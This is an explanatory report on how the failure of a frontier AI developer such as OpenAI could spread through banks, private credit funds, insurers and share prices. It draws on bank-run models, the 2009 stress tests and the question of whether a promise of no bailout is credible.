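Of the $3 trillion, more than $1 trillion is for leases that have not started. The rest is for guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses the goods. The Federal Reserve added up the payments at face value, so a dollar due in ten years counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. It says the result is "not directly comparable" with debt, and Barr called it a potential maximum. One developer's failure would trigger only the guarantees made on its behalf. The technology companies would also have to keep paying for buildings they had leased to serve that developer, with no customer to cover the cost.

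The $1 trillion of bank exposure is not an estimate of losses either. It includes loans to companies as safe as Microsoft and to utilities that have other customers. A 5% loss would total $50 billion across the banks. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test covers these exposures, and EconoTimes reports that the Fed still describes the banking system as sound and resilient.

The survey had only 23 respondents, so 87% is 20 people. In the spring, 10 of 20 had named AI. Respondents feared cyberattacks, complicated financing, and a slowdown in AI earnings that could bring down share prices generally, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The survey therefore shows that market professionals worry much more about AI than they did in the spring, but not that 87% of them expect a developer to fail.

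### Banks, private credit funds and insurers

Banks have often lent to the funds that lend to data-centre builders, rather than to the builders themselves. Shaping Tomorrow cites estimates from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries. Private credit funds worldwide held $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, and banks had given them about $220 billion of credit lines, some of it not yet borrowed. Commercial estimates of the credit lines range from $270 billion to $500 billion. These figures cover lending to every industry, and they put the amount banks have lent or promised at between a tenth and a third of what the funds hold. The funds' investors would usually lose money before the banks did, as in the invented deal.

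The ECB similarly finds that euro area banks have no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their strong links with funds and insurers.

The riskier slices of data-centre debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) and other private lenders. Business development companies are already under strain, with more money leaving than arriving. 樊 reports that they are still limiting withdrawals. These limits slow the spread of losses because the funds don't have to sell loans quickly. But an investor who needs cash and cannot withdraw it will sell something else, perhaps shares unrelated to AI.

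Some lending funds have also promised their borrowers credit on demand. If credit conditions tighten, many borrowers will ask for it at the same time, while the funds are short of cash. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that companies that need credit would then get less. A default on a Texas data centre's debt could therefore stop a chain of dental clinics in Ohio from getting a loan.

Private credit funds can also lose money when AI does well. Cook recalls that risky technology companies had to pay more to borrow after a large AI company released products aimed at the software industry. Worries about loans to software firms then contributed to the withdrawals from business development companies. If a fund has lent to both software firms and data centres, good news for AI may hurt the software firms and bad news may hurt the data centres. This mix spreads the fund's risk to some extent, but losses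 on software loans could also leave it with low reserves when a data centre defaults.

Life insurers are less vulnerable to sudden withdrawals than funds, because most policyholders cannot take their money out quickly without a penalty. But insurers' leverage (borrowing relative to their own capital) is high by historical standards, and their policyholders did not choose to invest in data centres.

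The IMF also tested how banks would cope with a severe downturn. Most came through, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test did not cover a developer's failure, but it suggests that some banks would have little room for extra losses if one happened during a recession.

### Falling share prices

OpenAI has no traded share price, so if it failed, investors would sell shares in its listed suppliers and perhaps in Anthropic. The resulting fall in share values could exceed all the losses on loans, as the $340 billion in the invented deal illustrates.

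A fall in share prices affects more people than those who lend to data centres. Americans' shareholdings have more than doubled relative to their income since 2010, according to the BIS, and this wealth has supported their spending. If it shrank, many of them would probably spend less. The Next Web (2026) quotes the BIS's warning that a major correction "could have larger macroeconomic consequences today than in the past". Governments would also find it harder to help than in the past, because they have more debt and higher borrowing costs.

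When share prices fall, investors who have borrowed to buy shares make the fall worse. Their lenders ask for more collateral, and investors who cannot provide it have to sell, which pushes prices down further. Vamvakidis and Wu say that investors have been borrowing to buy AI shares. Hedge funds' leverage is at its highest since records began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for much of it.

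Officials were worried about share prices before they were worried about debt. Ma (2026), in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, reported in February that the Federal Reserve's economists were not yet very concerned about technology companies' borrowing. By November the stability report had its section on that borrowing, but officials were still worried about share prices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that month that disappointing returns on AI could cause a large fall in share prices, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

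### Whether rivals could take over

A developer's failure would cost its investors money. If its models also stopped working, businesses that had built them into customer service or software development would have to find a replacement quickly. The ECB counts heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the risks to companies and public authorities.

A developer's customers would probably have some warning before it failed. Software faults, which Cook notes have already disrupted financial services, tend to come without notice, but a developer that is short of cash will usually be in the news for weeks before it fails. That gives customers time to test a rival's model. They would have much less time if a cloud company cut off the developer's servers over an unpaid bill.

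There are so few frontier developers that each one matters a great deal to its suppliers and users. The small number also makes it obvious which companies could replace one that failed, but how much they would help depends on why it failed.

Suppose OpenAI failed because its customers preferred Claude. OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion is about 59% of Anthropic's. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter, so it could plausibly take on most of OpenAI's customers within a few months if it had enough servers. OpenAI's suppliers would have servers to rent, and Amazon, which supplies both companies, might move capacity from one to the other. Lenders would then lose fairly little, although OpenAI's shareholders could lose everything. People who use ChatGPT for free would be worse off, since a rival would have less reason to take on users who bring costs and no revenue.

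If OpenAI failed because businesses had decided that AI was not worth the price, Anthropic would be losing customers too and would not need more servers. Chips would be hard to sell for close to what lenders had assumed.

In an intermediate case, demand is healthy but the industry has built too much capacity. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* covers a study by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, who models AI investment as a contest for a "few dominant positions". In his model, each company commits too much because it hopes to be one of the winners, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. If three developers have each rented enough capacity to serve half the market and one fails, the other two can serve the whole market without using the failed developer's capacity.

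A takeover by rivals would also leave customers depending on fewer companies. Those companies could charge more, and if one of them failed, customers would find it harder to replace.

### How far a developer resembles a bank

A bank can fail in days because its depositors can all ask for their money back at once. Its failure also threatens people's savings and the payments system. An AI developer has no depositors, and its shareholders can sell their shares but cannot make the company refund them. OpenAI also had no debt in March 2026. On this view, a developer's collapse would be a very large business failure, not a banking crisis.

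Some official findings support this. Cook said in May that even very ambitious plans for AI borrowing would be unlikely to bring leverage back to its peak before the 2008 crisis. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin published in January, concluded that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate".

By June the BIS was more worried, warning that an AI investment bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 crisis did, The Next Web reports. Zhang Tao, the BIS representative for Asia and the Pacific, said a correction could be much faster than past banking crises. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) reports that more of the investment now comes through hedge funds and private credit vehicles, which have less oversight than banks.

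These views conflict less than they seem to, because the warnings are mostly about AI as a whole disappointing investors, with many companies missing their forecasts together, rather than a single developer going bankrupt while its rivals prosper. Unlike a bank, a developer cannot suffer a run. That contrast is weaker for the funds and special-purpose companies that paid for the developer's data centres, because some of them must repay or refinance at short notice.

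Most of the first losses would fall on investors who chose the risk. OpenAI's backers bought shares that could make them very rich or become worthless. Chipmakers that invest in their customers, and funds that lend against chips at high interest rates, have made a similar choice. These investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars without endangering the wider financial system, provided they can absorb the losses without defaulting or selling assets in a panic.

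Losses become systemic when those who bear them have borrowed heavily or have promised cash to others. A hedge fund that has to sell shares lowers the price for everyone who holds them. A lending fund that runs out of cash stops lending to healthy businesses. Pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same few asset managers, so they may all sell at once, and the losses would reach pensioners who never chose to invest in AI. For this reason, Vamvakidis and Wu favour capital requirements and limits on banks' lending to these sectors.

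How far a failure spreads therefore depends largely on whether the large technology companies and chipmakers can pay what they have guaranteed. While they can, they absorb losses that would otherwise reach lenders, as the chipmaker does in the first version of the invented deal. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve found that the big cloud companies' strong cash flows had reduced their need to borrow until this year, unlike many companies in the telecoms boom of the 1990s. That cash is already being used up, as Alphabet's negative free cash flow in the third quarter shows.

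## How official scrutiny and investor confidence affect each other

The large technology companies can honour their guarantees only while lenders and shareholders trust them, and developers that depend on new funding need that trust even more. Investors can lose confidence even when a company's business has not changed, because each has to guess what the others will do. When officials examine a company and publish their findings, they may show that investors' fears were exaggerated or confirm them for everyone at once.

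### How a sound firm can fail

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how this works for banks in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Suppose a bank takes $1,000 from each of 100 depositors, keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out the other $80,000. In a year the borrowers will repay $96,000. Each depositor can take back the $1,000 at any time, or wait a year and receive $1,100.

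If 20 depositors need their money early, the cash covers them, and the loans bring in more than the $88,000 that the bank must pay the other 80. But if all 100 ask for their money today, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, for perhaps $48,000. With its cash, the bank then has $68,000, so the first 68 people in the queue are paid in full and the last 32 get nothing.

It is in each bank depositor's interest to do what they expect the others to do, whether that is leaving their money in or rushing to withdraw it. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so even a false rumour can start a run. Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance can prevent such runs. In their model, insured depositors have no reason to rush, so the insurer never has to pay.

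The model doesn't predict whether a given bank will suffer a run. Starting in the late 1990s, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed models that do, by assuming that each investor has slightly different information.

In a simple version, θ (theta) is the largest share of investors that a firm can lose and still survive. A firm with θ = 0.4 survives if 40% of them withdraw and fails if 41% do. An investor who stays gains R if the firm survives and loses L if it fails. An investor who withdraws neither gains nor loses.

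If everyone knew θ exactly, any firm with θ between 0 and 1 could go either way. Morris and Shin instead suppose that each investor has a private estimate that is slightly wrong. Consider an investor whose estimate leaves her undecided between staying and withdrawing. She can't tell whether the others have seen slightly better or slightly worse news than she has, so to her every share of withdrawals, from nobody to everybody, is equally likely. The chance that withdrawals stay within what the firm can bear is therefore just θ. At the threshold, which is written θ*, her expected gain from staying equals her expected loss:

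**θ\* × R = (1 − θ\*) × L, so θ\* = L / (R + L)**

Firms fail if they are below the threshold and survive if they are above it. If R and L are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so a firm with θ = 0.4 fails even though it would have survived if everyone had stayed.

### What an expected rescue changes

Now suppose that investors think the government will rescue a failing firm with probability p, and that a rescue pays them in full. An investor who stays then gains R even if the firm fails, provided the rescue comes. The threshold becomes:

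**θ\* = ((1 − p)L − pR) / ((1 − p)(R + L))**

When R equals L, the threshold is 0.5 if investors expect no rescue and one third if they see a 25% chance of one. With that chance, the firm with θ = 0.4 avoids a run and survives, so the government pays nothing. The possibility of a rescue makes each investor a little more willing to stay. Each also knows that the others are more willing to stay, which makes the firm safer and staying even more attractive.

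Expecting a rescue prevents some failures, but not all. Imagine 120 firms whose values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody expects a rescue, 60 of them fail. If investors correctly expect a 25% chance of rescue, 40 fail and the government rescues 10 of those. The other 20 that would have failed survive at no public cost.

Conversely, if an official convinces investors that no rescue will ever come, the firm with θ = 0.4 fails even though nothing about its business has changed.

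The effect of the expected rescue depends on what investors stand to gain and lose. The table gives the threshold for firms funded by three kinds of investor.

| Investors | R | L | No rescue expected | 25% chance of rescue | 50% chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders hoping to quadruple their money | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Investors with equal gains and losses | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
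| Lenders who earn 10 cents on the dollar and could lose 60 | 1 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Lenders pull out of firms that shareholders would still support, because lenders have little to gain by staying. A vague hope of rescue does little to keep them. In this example, they would stop withdrawing altogether only if they saw at least an 86% chance of rescue. Shareholders would stay at a much lower chance, but governments that rescue companies often let shareholders lose their money, so shareholders' own chance of rescue (p) may be near zero.

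The model also takes θ as fixed. In reality, a developer that can raise money cheaply because investors expect a rescue may sign more computing contracts, which makes it more vulnerable to collapse.

### How well the model fits a developer

A frontier developer has no depositors, so its investors can withdraw support only by refusing to join the next funding round, and rounds are slow. OpenAI's investors have had since September to decide about the current one, and they know that others have already committed about $11 billion. Bank depositors have to act within hours during a run, without knowing what other depositors will do.

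The model fits even less well when a developer has large strategic investors. A company such as Microsoft or SoftBank could cover a developer's shortfall alone, without guessing what thousands of others will do. Investors like these can also be pressed individually, which is impossible with a crowd of frightened depositors. One adviser told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with OpenAI's existing investors, according to Faisal. But if one of these investors publicly refused to help, the others would take it as very bad news.

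A long runway gives a developer a high θ. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to an unnamed source cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. If all of that is cash, it is well above the $88 billion that OpenAI's known fundraising implies, and it would last almost three years at this year's outflow of $45 billion. θ would then be effectively above 1 for the next year, because OpenAI could pay its bills even if no investor gave it more money. If its outflow doubled, the cash would last about 17 months.

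Other groups can leave much faster than shareholders. Lenders may refuse to refinance a company that owns data centres, suppliers may ask for payment in advance, and engineers may resign because they expect their colleagues to. Business customers may move to a rival within weeks if they doubt the developer will still exist next year. The bank-run model describes these groups fairly well, and losing them would leave the developer with less time before it runs out of money.

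### When scrutiny calms and when it alarms

Investors in the model rely on their own estimates of θ. An official report gives them all the same information at once. It should calm them if they had feared something worse or if it helps them tell sound firms from unsound ones, but it should alarm them if it reveals a shortfall that nobody has offered to fill. Silicon Valley Bank suffered a run in 2023 after it announced that it needed to raise capital.

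*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) weighs the arguments about publishing the results of bank stress tests, in which supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe downturn. It gives the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s as an example of the harm secrecy can do. Savings and loans, a type of American mortgage lender, paid variable interest to depositors but earned fixed interest on their loans. When rates rose, their mortgages lost value, but their accounts still showed the original figures. Valuing the mortgages at market prices would have exposed the problem earlier, and the government could probably have resolved it at lower cost.

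Publication also disciplines the supervisors, because outsiders can check whether a test was serious and whether anything happened to the banks that failed it. But Goldstein and Sapra identify four costs:

- **Less sharing of risk.** Banks lend to one another partly as insurance against bad luck. Once a test has named the weak ones, the others may stop lending to them.
- **Short-sighted management.** Managers may do whatever passes the test, even if it harms the bank later. A developer that had to show a certain amount of cash on 31 December could delay a training run until January.
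- **Overreaction.** Investors give public news too much weight, because they know that everyone else has seen it too.
- **Less private research.** Traders who expect an official verdict have less reason to investigate for themselves, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

The run model explains why investors overreact to official reports. An investor who privately believes that a firm is sound may still pull out after a bad report because she expects others to do so. A wrong report could therefore bring down a firm that would have survived if investors had relied on their own accurate estimates.

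Even so, Goldstein and Sapra favour publishing stress test results. They argue that publication makes the financial system as a whole more stable, though it can lead individual banks to behave less efficiently. Withholding results can also cause alarm. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a test of the damage Covid-19 could do, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure".

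### The 2009 bank stress tests

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, US supervisors began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets. Supervisors usually keep such examinations secret, but this time they published each bank's results because they thought it would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

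Supervisors gave the 19 banks two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one matching what most forecasters expected and one with a deeper, longer recession. The banks estimated their own losses, and the supervisors checked and adjusted the estimates. In the worse scenario, the banks would lose about $600 billion. Their loan losses would reach 9.1% over two years, more than in the worst years of the 1930s.

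To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with enough capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses. Its broad capital had to exceed 6% of its risk-weighted assets, and its common shares, which absorb losses first, had to exceed 4%. Nine banks passed. The other ten needed $185 billion more as of the end of 2008, but asset sales, restructured capital and better earnings than expected had already provided $110 billion, so they had about $75 billion left to raise.

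The ten banks had a month to write a plan for raising capital and six months to carry it out. If private investors would not supply the money, the banks could apply to the US Treasury for capital that would convert into common shares if needed. When the supervisors published the capital shortfalls, they also announced this source of money to cover them.

Nobody knew beforehand that publishing the banks' results would work. While the banks were seeing their results in private, Keith Hennessey, an economic adviser to President George W. Bush until January 2009, supported publication on his blog. Hennessey (2009) saw a small chance of panic and a much larger chance that better information would help. He also doubted that the results would stay secret for the ten days that regulators had planned.

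There was no panic. The Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten banks had met their targets by 9 November. The ten had raised $39 billion by issuing new shares and similar securities, and $9 billion by selling businesses and assets. Another $23 billion came from converting preferred shares into common shares, which improved the quality of their capital but brought in no new cash. Only GMAC, a lender to car buyers, still needed Treasury support.

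The Federal Reserve concluded that publishing the stress test results had helped increase public confidence, but it was judging its own programme. US share prices had reached their low on 9 March, two months before the results came out, and the Federal Reserve had greatly expanded its bond purchases later in March. Investors also bought $39 billion of shares in banks that had just failed the tests, which is better evidence than the recovery in share prices. But they knew that the Treasury already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks tested and had offered more, so the tests may have calmed investors only because a rescue was already under way.

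### OpenAI's revenue revision of October 2026

AI developers have not been through an official test of this kind, but investors have had several chances to react to new information about OpenAI's finances. The clearest case was on 8 October 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put its annualised revenue at close to $50 billion. Reports in late September, based on information given to investors, had put it at $70 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

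The $20 billion gap between two reported figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue reflects different ways of counting sales through partners, not lost sales. According to Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, the higher figure counted these sales the way Anthropic does because investors had wanted a direct comparison. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud company, for example, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI's lower figure sometimes leaves out the cloud company's share. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

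Share prices fell even though OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue grew by 77% in the third quarter. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5% that day, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, lost 8%, and the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The next day OpenAI tried again to reassure investors, this time with a revenue target (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*).

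Under the run model, one explanation is that OpenAI's ability to pay was the same as the day before, but investors' estimates of it had changed, and they knew that other investors' estimates had changed too. A simpler explanation is that some people had thought OpenAI could spend the $70 billion. For them, the revision was bad news about OpenAI's actual finances, because OpenAI cannot pay its computing bills with a partner's cut.

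Annualised revenue is easy to misunderstand. Companies usually calculate it by extending a month's or quarter's sales over a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes OpenAI's version as subscription income plus a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. If a business spends $1 million on OpenAI's models in September, that spending may add $12 million to annualised revenue, even if the business has not committed to spending anything in October.

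The table compares this episode with three others in 2026.

| Date | News | Share prices | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Oracle said it was highly confident that OpenAI could raise money | Oracle rose about 2%, then closed lower | Oracle was planning to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity |
| 28 April | OpenAI had reportedly missed revenue goals | Oracle fell about 5%, CoreWeave 7%, SoftBank nearly 10% | Elon Musk's $130 billion lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive was going to trial |
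| 8 October | OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion | Oracle fell 5.5%, CoreWeave 8%, Nvidia 2.9% | Share indexes were already down before the report |
| 4 December | OpenAI's annualised revenue was still near $50 billion | CoreWeave fell 12%, Nvidia 8% | Nvidia's chief executive had faced a Senate committee the day before |

The February case is the oddest because Oracle's statement was meant to reassure investors. According to *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’* (Roytburg, 2026), it reminded them that Oracle was borrowing to serve OpenAI. But Oracle's shareholders also had reason to dislike the sale of new shares. In April, the trial could have reduced confidence in OpenAI's management, but it is a less obvious reason for the 7% fall in CoreWeave's shares, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the revenue report.

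The December report was less bad for 2026 than it looked, because annualised revenue of $50 billion is almost enough for OpenAI to reach its forecast for the year. But it was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, and it makes the 2027 forecast, which is three times as high, much harder to believe. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day, which suggests that investors expected OpenAI's rivals to gain. Yet the Korean share index fell 5.2% and Nasdaq futures fell 2.6%, according to *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026). Some investors therefore probably drew conclusions about more than OpenAI.

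Nvidia's 8% fall in December shows how hard it is to separate the effects of financial news from those of official scrutiny. Either the news about OpenAI's sales or the Senate hearing could have caused most of the fall. One accusation at the hearing, that Nvidia is careless with sensitive chips, had nothing to do with OpenAI's sales.

In all four cases, the information came from the press or a supplier. The cases show that investors react strongly to news about OpenAI's finances, but not whether investors would trust a regulator's findings more.

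### What a stock-market listing forces a company to reveal

Going public is the closest thing to an official examination of a US developer. The company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The prospectus must include audited accounts and describe the main risks and the cash the company will need under its contracts. SEC staff can demand clearer explanations, and investors can sue if an important statement is false. But the SEC doesn't decide whether the company is sound or its shares are worth buying.

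These rules would clear up much of the confusion of October. OpenAI would have to publish revenue for fixed periods on one accounting basis. Under SEC guidance, companies should also define measures such as annualised revenue and explain how they calculate them. OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft so far, which lets it answer the SEC's questions in private, but it must publish the prospectus before it starts marketing the shares.

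Anthropic disclosed a large accounting loss and large computing commitments in its prospectus and still raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI, whose figures mostly reach the public through leaks, was meanwhile struggling to raise $20 billion. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that its investors were frustrated by how little they could see of its finances.

The contrast is consistent with the view that disclosure builds confidence even when some of the numbers are bad, but it doesn't prove it. Anthropic also had a much better business to disclose. It was generating cash, which gives a company more reason to publish early. Disclosure by one company can also hurt another. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." Once one company has disclosed its finances, investors may assume that a rival that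 hasn't is hiding something.

Once a company is listed, its regular financial reports leave less room for rumours, but one required disclosure can start a run. US accounting rules require managers to disclose any substantial doubt that the company can meet its obligations over the coming year. Suppliers who read such a warning may demand cash in advance, leaving the company unable to pay. OpenAI is probably far from having to give such a warning if it does hold $130 billion in cash.

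### Whether official warnings move investors

Officials have so far warned about AI in general, and Anthropic's listing suggests that such warnings do little to stop a strong company from raising money. Barr gave his speech on AI and financial stability on 16 November, three days before Anthropic began trading. On the day trading began, Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported concerns at the European Central Bank and among the Federal Reserve's interest-rate setters. Anthropic's shares still closed at just over $97, 17% above their offer price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

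The shares had opened at $111.50, so they lost about 13% during the day. The warnings may have contributed. But the minutes that recorded the rate setters' concern about AI also showed that some of them had suggested raising interest rates by half a percentage point in December, which would depress most shares. Some early buyers were probably also taking quick profits.

It is just as hard to show that investors' fears bring official scrutiny. The Federal Reserve publishes its stability report and minutes on a schedule, so they would have appeared in November whatever had happened to OpenAI's revenue. The new section on data-centre borrowing is better evidence of official concern than the timing, but the growth in borrowing was enough to justify that section even without investors' fears.

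Politics can also start the loop. Landymore attributes part of the autumn decline in AI shares to fears of a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. If investors hold back because they expect new rules, developers will find it harder to raise money. Those difficulties may then become an argument for the rules, even if the politicians who first proposed them had other reasons.

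### What a stress test for AI developers would need

A stress test of AI developers would need an authority that can see their contracts and accounts. When supervisors tested the large US banks in 2009, they already had examiners working inside those banks. No agency has that access to AI developers, and a first test based on whatever the companies chose to provide would convince few people.

The test would also need common definitions, since counting OpenAI's revenue one way and Anthropic's another would repeat the confusion of October. It would need a different passing standard from the one for banks, which is based on capital, or what is left after losses. Most of a developer's value is a forecast, so its capital would be harder to check than its cash. The test could instead measure whether a developer has enough cash and committed funding to pay its bills for two years without new investors.

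OpenAI would pass that test at its present outflow, since it would need $90 billion and appears to have $130 billion. If its outflow doubled, it would need $180 billion and fall $50 billion short. But doubling the outflow wouldn't work as a common scenario for all companies, because Anthropic had none in the first half of 2026. Whoever runs the test would have to specify a change in the market, such as prices falling by a third and sales not growing for a year, and then work out the effect on each company.

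Officials would do better to test all the developers' finances at once, on a date set well in advance. A sudden inspection of OpenAI alone would make investors think something was wrong before the inspectors had found anything. The test should also include suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which may have less cash to spare than the developers that rent from them.

How much to publish is a harder choice. Goldstein and Sapra recommend that supervisors keep their exact models secret, so that banks can't prepare for the test, but publish detailed exposures, so that outsiders can spot cheating, according to Chicago Booth, Sapra's business school. For an AI developer, the equivalent of those exposures would be a list of its computing commitments by supplier and year, which would be useful to its competitors. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Philadelphia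 Federal Reserve, presents a model in which disclosure is the better policy when the regulator's own model is relatively inaccurate. The first official model of an AI developer would almost certainly be inaccurate, which is a further reason to publish.

Above all, a developer that failed the test would need a source of capital. The $50 billion in the example is more than four times what OpenAI has raised this autumn. Strategic investors could promise the money in advance, or suppliers could accept shares in place of some of what they are owed, much as banks converted preferred shares into common shares in 2009. But the scenario that left the developer short of capital would also hurt the chipmakers and cloud companies that had made these promises.

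Only a government could make a promise that didn't depend on the AI market. Without such a promise, publishing the results might only show investors which developer to abandon. But the promise would also lead investors to raise their estimate of p for every developer, including those that had passed. In 2009 few people doubted that the Treasury would provide more money, because it had already put so much into the banks. Investors in AI developers have no similar record on which to base their expectations.

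## Whether a promise not to rescue AI developers can be believed

Without such a record, investors have to go by what officials say and judge whether they would keep their word. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout of AI. Such a promise faces what economists call a commitment problem. It is easy to make while every developer is paying its bills, but keeping it after a failure could do great damage, and the government may then prefer to break it.

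### The choice after a failure

Suppose a developer can't pay its suppliers. C is what the government would lose by rescuing it, including the money it wouldn't get back and the political support it would lose for helping an unpopular company. D is the damage if the developer fails, such as lost jobs, falling share prices and lower tax receipts. If D is greater than C, the government is better off with a rescue, whatever it promised.

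Suppose rescuing a developer would cost the government 60 and its failure would cause damage of 50. The government would let it fail, even without having promised to. If the government also owned shares that would be worth 15 if the developer survived and nothing if it failed, the loss from failure would rise to 65 and the government would pay the 60, so the shareholding alone would reverse its decision.

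Breaking a promise may have a cost of its own, B, because officials lose credibility and other companies start to take more risk. With a public stake worth S, the government rescues the developer if:

**D + S > C + B**

| Situation | Cost of letting it fail | Cost of rescuing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public stake | 50 | 60 | Let it fail |
| Public stake worth 15 | 65 | 60 | Rescue |
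| Same stake, and breaking a promise costs 10 | 65 | 70 | Let it fail |
| Same stake and promise, but a wider crisis adds 20 to the damage | 85 | 70 | Rescue |

A promise not to rescue AI developers can therefore work, but it is least reliable in a wider crisis, when lenders most want to know whether they will be repaid.

The government's stake affects its decision to intervene only if the rescue preserves the shares. If the government keeps the models running but lets shareholders lose everything, it loses its 15 whether or not it intervenes. A government that owns shares therefore has a reason to choose a rescue that also protects private shareholders.

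Investors have to guess at these numbers. If they think the damage is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 80, and a rescue costs 60, they see a 40% chance of rescue. A public stake worth 15 raises that chance to 70%, because any damage above 45 would then justify a rescue. If lenders could earn 10 cents on the dollar or lose 60, the run model described earlier implies that a company would need to be able to withstand 76% of them leaving to be safe from a run at the lower chance of rescue, but only 52% at the higher one. The stake would therefore help protect the company even if the government never spent anything.

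A developer that expects to be rescued may also choose a riskier plan. For example, a careful plan might earn its shareholders 10 for certain, while a more ambitious plan has an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 30. Without a rescue, the ambitious plan averages 5, so shareholders prefer the careful one. But the ambitious plan involves so many suppliers and lenders that its failure would cause 70 in damage, and the government would pay 60 to prevent that. If the rescue spares shareholders their loss, the ambitious plan is worth 20 to them on average and costs the government an average of 30. Shareholders then choose the ambitious plan, and if it fails, the government breaks a promise it sincerely meant to keep.

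If the rescue wiped out the shareholders instead, they would still lose 30 in the bad outcome, so they would choose the careful plan. But lenders who expected to be repaid might still charge too little interest.

### Soft budget constraints and political connections

The economist János Kornai studied a similar problem in the state-owned factories of socialist Hungary. A company has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its spending from its own income or close. The constraint is soft if the company can count on someone else, usually the state, to cover the shortfall. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), Kornai listed four ways to cover it: subsidies, tax relief, credit that the company need not repay on time, and official prices that rise with its costs. Managers who expect such help pay less attention to costs and ask for more investment than their sales can support.

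Hungary's factories received help year after year, so their managers had good reason to expect more. Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic have no such experience. But Kornai's list shows that a government can soften a company's budget constraint without announcing a bailout, for example by repeatedly granting it tax relief.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 how a lender can end up rescuing a borrower even if it wants to be strict. Suppose a lender has put 10 into a project that needs another 5 to finish and will then repay 8. The first 10 is gone either way, so the lender gains 3 by paying the 5, even though the project loses 7 overall. A borrower who foresees this has little reason to avoid bad projects. A government with a stake in OpenAI would be in a similar position. Microsoft and SoftBank, which have already invested, are in it now.

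Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers whether AI developers take too little care because they expect the government to limit their losses. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, calls this charity hazard. He sets two conditions for it:

- A catastrophe caused by AI would have to be large enough to force the government into an emergency response.
- The government would have to see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that it would prop it up afterwards.

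Trout thinks the potential for catastrophe already meets the first condition, because nobody can yet rule out disasters such as an AI system helping a criminal build a biological weapon. He thinks the second looks increasingly likely to hold, since administrations of both parties have come to see AI as critical. The government could help through a favourable loan or contract, or by cleaning up the damage and compensating victims at its own expense.

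An AI developer that runs out of cash has not caused a catastrophe, so its financial losses alone would have to be large enough to compel the government to intervene. Trout's second condition would still apply, but it concerns the industry as a whole, and a government could want a strong AI industry without caring whether OpenAI was part of it.

Trout adds that developers can count less on help if the public is likely to demand harsh regulation after an accident. To some extent, he treats backlash and bailout as alternatives. Voters would probably be less angry with a company that had lost its investors' money than with one that had caused deaths, but they might still object to paying its debts.

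Politicians may also help companies because they know the people who own or run them. Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell tested this in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (2006). They matched 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries with unconnected companies of similar size in the same country and industry. They counted a company as connected if one of its top officers or large shareholders was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or had close ties to one. They looked for government bailouts from 1997 to 2002.

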